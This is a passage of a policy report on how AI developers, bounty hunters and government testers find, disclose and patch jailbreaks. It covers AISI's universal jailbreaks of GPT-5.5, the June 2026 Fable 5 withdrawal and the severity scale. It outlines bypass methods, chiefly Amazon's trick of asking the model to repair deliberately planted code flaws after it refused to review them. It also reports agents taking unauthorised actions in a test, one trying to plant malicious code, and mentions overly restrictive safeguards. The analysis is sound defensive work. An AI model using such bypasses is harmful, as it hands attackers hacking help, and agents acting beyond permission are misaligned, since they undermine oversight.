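A more promising use of automation is to detect jailbreaks by their effects. *JailbreaksOverTime* also tests a monitor that starts with prompts that produced a harmful answer. It replaces the harmful request in each prompt with ten others and checks whether the same wording gets harmful answers to those too. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts in the two unfamiliar kinds of attack, far more than the self-trained detector. But it can't find narrow jailbreaks, which stop working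 when the request changes, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* therefore suggests using it to alert analysts instead of retraining a filter directly. At Sangfor, such a monitor could give the blue team some of its 30 examples before a customer complained.

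## How findings reach developers: outside researchers, bounties and government testers

Sangfor hears about many gaps in its filter from business customers. Developers of general-purpose models learn of jailbreaks in several other ways, and how they learn of one largely determines how long they have to respond.

| Route | Who learns first | Time before others can use the jailbreak | Who retests the fix |
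|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from another company | The company that found it, then its competitors | Until publication | Usually each developer, on its own model |
| Government testing before release | The testers and the developer | Until launch, which the developer can postpone | The testers, if they get the final version |
| Bounty report | The researcher, then the developer | As long as the researcher keeps it secret | Mostly the developer |
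| Monitoring of forums and black markets | Sellers and buyers | Probably none | Mostly the developer |
| Public posting | Everyone at once | None | Anyone who wants to |

Even the longer periods are uncertain, because someone else may find the same jailbreak independently.

### Warnings between companies

Many jailbreaks work on models from several companies, so a developer that finds one may need to warn its competitors. Microsoft and Anthropic both warned competitors in 2024 about attacks that Peng and colleagues later included in RapidResponseBench.

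Microsoft tested the Skeleton Key jailbreak in April and May 2024 on seven models from six other companies. It privately told other AI providers about the attack, then published a description in late June. By then it had updated its Copilot assistants and adapted a prompt filter on its Azure cloud service to detect the attack. The other companies had at most about three months' notice.

Anthropic briefed other developers on many-shot jailbreaking before publishing its research on it in April 2024, and shared the details confidentially with academic researchers. When it retrained its model to resist the attack, the attack still worked but took longer. Checking and altering prompts before they reached the model was much more effective, and in one test cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

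Anthropic published partly to get more researchers working on a solution, and partly to deal with such attacks before models could do serious harm. The second reason was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because a jailbreak published today may unlock a model that is good at hacking.

Both companies described their own fixes, but neither reported whether other companies' fixes worked. A developer that receives a warning has to try the attack on its own model, patch the model and check the patch, and it has little reason to publicise a failure.

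### Government tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model's release in April 2026. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to OpenAI's system card, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in agentic settings, where a model carries out a task in many steps, often using software tools.

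GPT-5.5 was capable enough at hacking for a jailbreak to matter. In a separate AISI test, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The simulation lacked many of the defences a real company would have.

OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards after AISI reported the jailbreak, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. It lists those campaigns separately from AISI's test, so the claim doesn't show that the fix for AISI's jailbreak worked.

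A short delay would probably have been enough to find out. Rerunning a known attack should take much less time than developing it, although AISI would also have needed time to try variants.

OpenAI and AISI put GPT-5.6 through several rounds of testing and repair. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but doesn't say that AISI confirmed the final fixes. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

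OpenAI gave AISI information that ordinary attackers lack: the exact wording of the safety policy, live feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt, and the written reasoning of the model that decides what to block. An attacker without this information would probably need longer. But criminals can keep trying for months after launch, and some may get similar feedback by watching which requests fail.

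OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks involving software vulnerabilities. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking turned on, the attacker initially solved 10.0% of the tasks, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

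This is a good way to check a fix because it measures what an attacker can still accomplish, but it covers only that one attack. OpenAI's search didn't make AISI's work redundant. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for over a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

Developers can decline this kind of testing. Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Outside tests also carry risks. In an earlier AISI exercise with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a person rejected it. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations.

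### Did AISI find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5?

Anthropic's statements about Fable 5 seem to conflict with accounts of AISI's work. In its launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also said that outside red-teaming organisations had found none for long agentic tasks, although AISI "has made progress towards one" in a brief initial test. At the end of June, Anthropic said again that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the model.

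CNAS's summary of the model's system card is more worrying. AISI had a jailbreak for single-turn conversations (one request and one answer) within hours and extended it to agentic work within days.

The accounts are compatible because Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak strictly, as one that lets someone use the model as if the safeguards were not there. A jailbreak doesn't qualify if it works only in very limited contexts or needs extra effort to adapt to each new situation. AISI could therefore have had a jailbreak that worked on some agentic tasks but didn't meet this definition. CNAS calls AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 universal but doesn't use the word for the one against Fable 5.

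According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the evidence suggests that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This fairly describes the bounty participants' experience but fits less well with AISI's progress within days, unless Anthropic meant extremely difficult for less skilled attackers.

The difference in definitions also makes it hard to compare the two companies' models. OpenAI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on many prohibited requests without a redesign for each one. As an even simpler first check, its private testers looked at whether an attack produced prohibited answers on multiple examples. Some attacks that count as universal at OpenAI might not at Anthropic. It would be more informative if both companies reported how many of a fixed set of agentic tasks an attacker could complete, as OpenAI did with CyberGym.

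Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1. This does not rule out a jailbreak that works on many requests but falls below the critical level.

### What bounties pay for

Anthropic's 2025 bounty offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It paid more for jailbreaks that produced better answers and worked on more requests. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour.

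Participants can't expect to earn that much, because most of them fail. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, the $55,000 in prizes came to about $15 per hour of participants' time. A researcher who expects to earn so little may prefer paid consulting, or may take part mainly out of curiosity or for recognition.

OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5 offered a similar top reward of $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its questions, and $10,000 for the first team to get them using several different prompts. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI again asked for universal jailbreaks and chose researchers by invitation and application, according to OpenAI text quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT 5.5*. Selecting participants helps keep jailbreaks secret, but it excludes people who find one by accident and haven't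 applied.

Anthropic has published more about what its bounty achieved. The 2025 bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had fixes available for all of them. It also collected successful attacks from bounty testing of an early version of its classifiers and ran them against later versions. The classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack blocked 93.1% of them, and the version planned for release blocked 98.3%, which cut the share that got through by about three quarters. However, the attackers had no chance to adapt, as in Anthropic's test of proliferation.

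A bounty can also test a developer's monitoring. Anthropic knows that participants in its bounty programme are trying to get past its filters, so it can count how many of their successful attempts its monitoring classifiers detect. It can't do this with ordinary traffic because it doesn't know how many attacks it has missed.

Paying only for universal jailbreaks gives researchers little reason to report narrow ones, even though these can cause a lot of trouble. Anthropic described the jailbreak in Amazon's June 2026 report on Fable 5 as potentially narrow. Anthropic's newer programme on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws, accepts any potential cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, but the posts announcing it don't mention a reward. Anthropic doesn't count techniques that reveal the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as cybersecurity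 risks, and publishes those prompts itself.

Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. If it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately. It also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix for Amazon's finding. If Anthropic shares new safeguards as promised, outside testers will check some fixes for jailbreaks reported through the bounty, whereas AISI did not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

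### Black markets and customer traffic

Some people who find a jailbreak would rather sell it than report it, so Anthropic's contractors watch black markets as well as public forums. They also look for stolen access keys. A key stolen from an organisation exempt from the filters lets an attacker avoid them without a jailbreak, and Anthropic can then cancel the key.

This monitoring usually comes too late to prevent the first misuse. By the time a contractor finds an advertisement, the seller may already have customers. The contractor may also have to obtain the prompt so the developer can try to reproduce the attack, because sellers have an incentive to advertise jailbreaks that don't work.

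Anthropic thinks that attackers are unlikely to get weapons help from a jailbreak bought in secret. The seller would need every buyer to keep quiet, even though any of them could report the jailbreak and claim the bounty. Buyers would also increase their own risk of being detected. This argument is reasonable for weapons, where there are probably few buyers. It is weaker for hacking, because criminals who expect to make far more than $26,000 from an attack have little reason to claim a bounty.

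A developer can also use black-market prices to judge whether its bounty is too small. Anthropic planned to look for evidence that universal jailbreaks were worth more than it was paying, and to consider raising its rewards if they were. If any change seriously weakened its case that the safeguards were adequate, a senior official would have to investigate and act within 30 days. That deadline is for reconsidering the safeguards as a whole, and individual patches should come much sooner.

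When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said this would help it find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and harmless requests that its filters had wrongly blocked. Anthropic now holds business customers' data for longer, but it promises not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it.

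### A public claim about Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's launch, Pliny, a pseudonymous user known for jailbreaking new models, posted an alleged bypass. Anthropic disputed the claim, as reported in VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. If someone posts a working jailbreak without warning the developer first, attackers can try it as soon as the developer can.

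A public claim is also hard to judge from a screenshot, which doesn't show whether the answer is correct or how large the capability gain is. The developer can check both, but it has an interest in playing down the result. At the end of June, Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor, meaning they mostly stayed within its safety margin. An independent tester with access to the prompts could settle such disputes more convincingly.

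Most published techniques seem to stop working on well-defended models. Anthropic reports that an outside partner tried 30 public techniques on Fable 5 and got no help with harmful single-turn cyber requests. This is reassuring about old attacks, but VPNCentral points out that single-prompt tests may miss risks that appear in long conversations or when a model uses tools. AISI's work on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 suggests that skilled testers can still find new attacks in these settings.

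### Standard reports, legal protection and secrecy

Researchers who want to report a jailbreak often have to deal with each company separately, under different rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes, borrowed largely from software security.

They first propose a standard report for flaws in AI systems. A researcher would record which system and version had the flaw, what happened, how to reproduce it and which policy it violated. The version matters because companies often update their models and filters, and a developer that tests a different version might wrongly conclude that the report was false. A standard form would make it easier to send the same report to several companies.

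The second proposal is for developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and give researchers a legal safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Jailbreak researchers particularly need this protection because their accounts look much like attackers' accounts, with one blocked request after another. Without it, they could lose their accounts or face legal action for work that helps the developer.

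A safe harbour could also give attackers an excuse, since someone caught trying to get weapons instructions could claim to be doing research. Clear rules would reduce this problem, for example by requiring researchers to report findings promptly and not to circulate dangerous answers. A developer could also continue to block harmful requests, since a safe harbour would protect researchers from punishment without entitling them to answers.

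Finally, Longpre and colleagues want a shared system for passing reports to every developer that a flaw may affect. Microsoft had to arrange this itself for Skeleton Key, and an independent researcher may not know whom to contact. CNAS proposes a similar system for the US government, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of new jailbreaks, share information across government and decide when to authorise public disclosure. They would also meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

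The two proposals could conflict over publication. A researcher might want to publish because a company had ignored a report, while a government might prefer to keep the flaw secret. Giving the government the final decision would help prevent dangerous disclosures, but it could protect a developer from justified criticism. An agency that uses jailbreaks in its own intelligence work would have a further reason to keep them secret.

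Researchers have good reason not to publish the exact prompts. Attackers can use them immediately and may adapt them to other companies' models. A later patch won't protect copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this concern by giving a technique the lowest discoverability score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Other developers also don't need publication to defend themselves. In RapidResponseBench, one example from each family of jailbreaks was enough to block most similar attacks, and a researcher can send one example privately.

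But if AISI can develop a universal jailbreak in six hours, another skilled team may soon find the same one, even if the details are kept secret. Outside researchers also need some details to check whether a company has fixed a problem. A reasonable compromise is to give the full prompts to affected developers and trusted testers, and later publish the general type of attack, the models affected and the results of retesting.

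A single deadline for publishing jailbreak findings would be hard to set. Anthropic can often block a jailbreak within ten days, so the 90 days that software researchers often allow would usually be far too long. But some attacks could take months to fix, and publishing after ten days would let anyone who could reconstruct them use them before then.

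## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Developers normally decide how to respond to a reported jailbreak, but in June 2026 the US government intervened before Anthropic had changed anything. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Three days after the model's release, Anthropic shut it off for every user to comply with an export-control order. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

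### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Times in the table are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon and other companies start calling senior officials about Fable 5 |
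| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

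The times for 12 June come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies on unnamed sources on both sides. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

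The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) explains that US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a non-citizen as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Businesses in finance, health care and critical infrastructure lost without notice a model they had built into their daily operations (Miami Herald, *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged*, 2026, originally from TheStreet). They could still use Anthropic's other models.

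### What Amazon's researchers did

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion. She says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the paper.

The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and added new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when they asked it to. They then used a manual process with several steps to turn the output into scripts that test the fixes.

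A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so the repair shows where the flaw was. Suppose a pupil gives the homework assistant a worksheet full of wrong answers and asks it to correct the mistakes. The corrections are the answers the assistant was supposed to withhold, but a teacher might make the same request for a good reason. Programmers ask models to fix code all the time, so the request alone gives a filter very little evidence of misuse.

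A script that tests a repair can be close to an attack, because it may have to do whatever used to break the program. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That sounds more serious than Moussouris's account, but both may be describing the same kind of script.

### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

News reports conflict on whether Amazon warned Anthropic before going to the government. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first. The Miami Herald article says Amazon reported the jailbreak to the Commerce Department before informing Anthropic. Neither gives a source for its claim. Kahn, writing three days after the order, said it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Axios describes Amazon's call to officials on the Thursday night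 but doesn't say whether Amazon had already spoken to Anthropic. Anthropic's two posts about the episode don't say how the company got the report.

Anthropic seems to have had the paper before the order. Moussouris writes that Anthropic asked for her view when nobody expected export controls. Kahn reports that an unnamed source suggested to Axios that consulting her might have contributed to the order, because the administration regarded her as a political opponent. But Anthropic could have received the paper after Amazon called the government, so this doesn't settle whether it or the government heard first.

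If Amazon did tell Anthropic first, it probably gave little notice, because it called officials only two days after the release. Anthropic could have had more than two days' notice only if Amazon had tested the model before release.

Amazon's reason for testing the model is also unclear. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. If so, Amazon may have been answering officials rather than choosing to bypass Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026),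 which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Most of what is known about the government's case comes from unnamed officials and people close to them. They told Axios that Amazon had accessed parts of Mythos's capabilities that threatened national security. At least five other companies called senior officials about the model. Officials then spent hours (nearly 24, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Financial Express) trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

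Semafor reported a more alarming suspicion, repeated by Financial Express, that a group linked to China might already have used the technique. It was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this concern with it and that it blocks access from inside China. That block might not stop a group connecting through another country, so Anthropic's reply doesn't rule out the suspicion.

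In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. The order gave no details, and the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that requiring every developer to withdraw models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Some of this conflict comes from treating a refusal to withdraw the model as a refusal to fix it. Anthropic resisted withdrawal. It also announced no patch in its statement that day, which lends some support to the officials' complaint. However, Anthropic had estimated that it would often need 1 to 10 days to block a new jailbreak, so it could hardly have trained, tested and deployed a classifier between Thursday night and Friday afternoon. It could have promised one, and the source's comment suggests that a firm promise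 might have been enough, though there is no way to check this.

The government's motives are also in dispute. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and CyberScoop reported that Senator Warner asked whether the order reflected "objective national security concerns or something else". Hostility towards the company makes it more important to look at the technical evidence, which others can check, but it doesn't show that officials were wrong about the jailbreak.

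### What weaker models could do

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic also had eight models attempt the report's single exploit demonstration, and all of them reproduced it, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

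Anthropic's own comparison is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but others could repeat the comparison fairly easily with the same code. Known vulnerabilities are an easy test because a model's training data may include descriptions of them. The planted ones are more informative because they couldn't have been in any model's training data.

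The comparison is weaker evidence of what the technique could do with harder code. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If someone asked Fable 5 to fix a large and unfamiliar program, it might repair flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, and the repairs would reveal those flaws. All eight models could match the published demonstration and still fall behind on a harder one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but testing that claim properly would require comparing the models on difficult code as well as on Amazon's examples.

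Officials might have had this gap between the models in mind. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. But Mythos was notable mainly for its ability to find several vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack by itself. According to Kahn, Amazon's technique, as Moussouris described it, didn't unlock that ability.

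Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had 126 signatures when SC Media published *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that losing Fable 5 would hurt defenders while attackers kept using other models. The letter is useful evidence of what defenders need but weaker evidence about this jailbreak, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the paper.

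Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the original and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the finding but attributes it to Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's testers thought well of the original safeguards, whose failure had prompted the department's order. Strong safeguards can have a gap, so this finding doesn't show how serious the testers considered Amazon's bypass.

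### The new classifier

Anthropic could leave the technique alone, block it, or remove the model's code-fixing ability altogether. It could reasonably argue for leaving the technique alone because it considered the behaviour part of its safety margin, which it had made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

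Anthropic chose to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report and worked with the government on a classifier that targets it. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

By Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so an attacker whose blocked request falls back to this weaker model may get much the same help. The classifier's main benefit is therefore to stop attackers from using Fable 5 on harder code, where it might do better than Opus 4.8. The fallback also makes false positives less harmful to legitimate programmers, because a somewhat worse answer is usually better than a refusal.

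Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that the rest may produce information too vague to help an attacker. Its post doesn't include the number of attempts. If there were 200 and one got through, the true failure rate could plausibly be almost 3%. The 99% figure also covers only "the specific technique" in the report, with no separate result for altered versions. If altered attacks were 16 times as likely to get through, as in RapidResponseBench, a 1% failure rate would become 16%, though applying that ratio here is only a guess.

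The extra false positives in routine coding are indirect evidence that the classifier covers more than Amazon's exact wording, because a filter that recognised only a few phrases would probably affect ordinary programmers less. But they don't show that it catches harmful variants of the technique. To find out, a tester would have to ask for the same help in many other ways, including over several messages, and measure how much useful information each attempt produced.

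It is also unclear how much the fix hindered programmers. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users were already complaining that the model was too restrictive. Anthropic's June post gives no updated figure. In July, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power. Her prediction was half right, since Anthropic could block the technique as reported but made the model less useful for defence by doing so. Anthropic promised to reduce the errors, and released Fable 5.1 partly in response to complaints about Fable 5's safeguards.

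The government also obtained commitments beyond the classifier. In exchange for an end to the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

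### Why Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days

After blocking a reported technique, a developer can then search past traffic to find out whether anyone else has used it, but only if it has kept that traffic. Before Fable 5, Anthropic discarded some business customers' prompts and answers after processing them, an arrangement called zero data retention. For Fable 5 and similar models, it required these customers to accept 30 days of storage.

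Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of ordinary requests, but flags 30 of the 300 requests from one account. A single flag would mean little, but 30 is five times the number expected from normal use. An attacker can also split a task into parts that look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone asking about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

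Stored traffic also gives a developer the successful prompts it needs to retrain a classifier. Anthropic could in principle have searched the traffic since Fable 5's launch for other uses of Amazon's technique, which would have helped test the suspicion about the China-linked group. The search would have been difficult, though, because someone using the technique would look much like a programmer fixing code.

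In exchange for these benefits, customers gave up some control of confidential data. Anthropic deletes most of it after 30 days and allows only a small set of approved reviewers to read flagged conversations. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many banks, healthcare providers and law firms still found storage unacceptable, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. Anthropic had warned in a risk report of "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

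The competitors didn't follow. In August, OpenAI announced that it was testing a system that looks for patterns across conversations and sends the company a limited warning signal without the prompts or answers. Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys that the customers control.

Anthropic announced a similar alternative in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Warnings go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations. The rollout is due to start in the autumn, and until then eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable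 5.1 with zero retention. Other customers must still accept 30-day storage for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

The new system should preserve much of the ability to detect misuse, but it could make new jailbreaks harder to study. If a customer investigates a warning but doesn't share the prompts, Anthropic will have no example for retraining its classifier. Customers will also need people to review the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank has more reason to investigate a stolen access key than to document a jailbreak for its supplier. Anthropic could reduce the problem by asking customers to share flagged prompts after removing confidential details. The interim arrangement is a bigger concern, because eligible customers have zero retention before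 the replacement is ready.

### Patching the model or withdrawing it first

The choice between patching and withdrawal depends on what people would lose each day under either option. If the model stays available, attackers may use the jailbreak until the patch is ready. If the developer withdraws the model, legitimate users lose all its benefits for the same period. The extra harm from the jailbreak is only what it lets attackers do beyond what they could do with other tools. A slow patch alone isn't enough to justify withdrawal, because it increases the losses under both options. It becomes a stronger reason if the jailbreak is likely to spread before the patch is ready.

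The case for withdrawal is strongest in the first hours, when nobody knows how serious a jailbreak is. Shutting off the model blocks even variants that no one has thought of, which a classifier trained on one technique may miss. Withdrawal can also be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

These arguments had some force on 12 June. Officials had a warning from a company with serious security expertise, and may have suspected that attackers were already using the technique. It was also simple enough to spread quickly. If Fable 5 had still been available when Moussouris described the method in public, anyone could have tried it. (She published her account in response to the order, however, so the method might otherwise have stayed private for longer.)

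But uncertainty could justify only a short pause. Anthropic already had evidence on 12 June that other models could find the vulnerabilities, and government testers could probably have checked this within a day or two. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, much longer than the 1 to 10 days that Anthropic normally allowed for a patch. Neither Anthropic nor the government has explained how much of that time was spent training the classifier, testing it or negotiating.

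The order was also poorly matched to the problem. A user's nationality does not affect whether the jailbreak works. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, so its approved users had little need for a bypass, yet they lost access too. The government sensibly restored Mythos 5 to some of them first.

The argument that other models remained available supports patching only to the extent that those models were comparable. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government's reversal showed how hard the controls were to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had agreed to new safeguards, so the reversal could equally mean that officials had got what they wanted.

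Another argument for withdrawal is that it puts pressure on the developer. Anthropic had dismissed the finding as minor, but by the end of June it had trained a new classifier and made several commitments. It might have done much of this anyway. Pressure can also backfire, because a developer that could lose its main product within hours may be less willing to confirm a jailbreak or show the evidence to outside experts.

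Keeping the model available also had a weakness, because Anthropic would have been judging a flaw in its own product and had a strong commercial reason to call it minor. An independent test on difficult code would have been a better basis for the decision than Anthropic's assurances or a private warning from Amazon.

Anthropic could also have restricted only the affected function. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have sent all code-repair requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days while it trained the classifier. That would have seriously inconvenienced programmers, but it would not have affected people using Fable 5 for other work, and Glasswing partners could have kept Mythos 5. The restriction would have been less secure than a full withdrawal, because some attackers would have disguised their requests as other kinds of coding.

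On the published evidence, a temporary restriction followed by a patch would have been the better response, because the demonstrated capability gain was close to zero and the shutdown took a useful tool away from defenders. The case for a shutdown would have been stronger if Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to combine several vulnerabilities into a working attack, as Mythos can. Weaker models might not have been able to do the same, and even a few days of access could have allowed damage that a later patch could not undo.

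## Grading a jailbreak: the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and US officials had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak when they argued over Fable 5. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic outlined the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was drafting with other companies, and published a fuller draft within days. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A shared scale would help developers decide which reports to deal with first and help governments decide when to step in.

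### Four categories of cyber use

A jailbreak's severity depends on what it unblocks, so Anthropic published the draft with a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
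| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow |

Some of the prohibited activities have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise hiding from security software to test whether their own systems would detect it. Anthropic still blocks help with this because it is common in real attacks and could do a lot of harm. In the high-risk category, the same work can be a paid security test or a crime, depending on who does it and with whose permission.

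Searching for vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use category. If other widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic would like Fable 5 to find and fix it too, because Anthropic thinks this helps defenders more than attackers. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, Anthropic wants the search blocked. The boundary therefore moves whenever another company releases a better model. The boundary is also awkward to enforce, because a classifier would have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

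### The four axes

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

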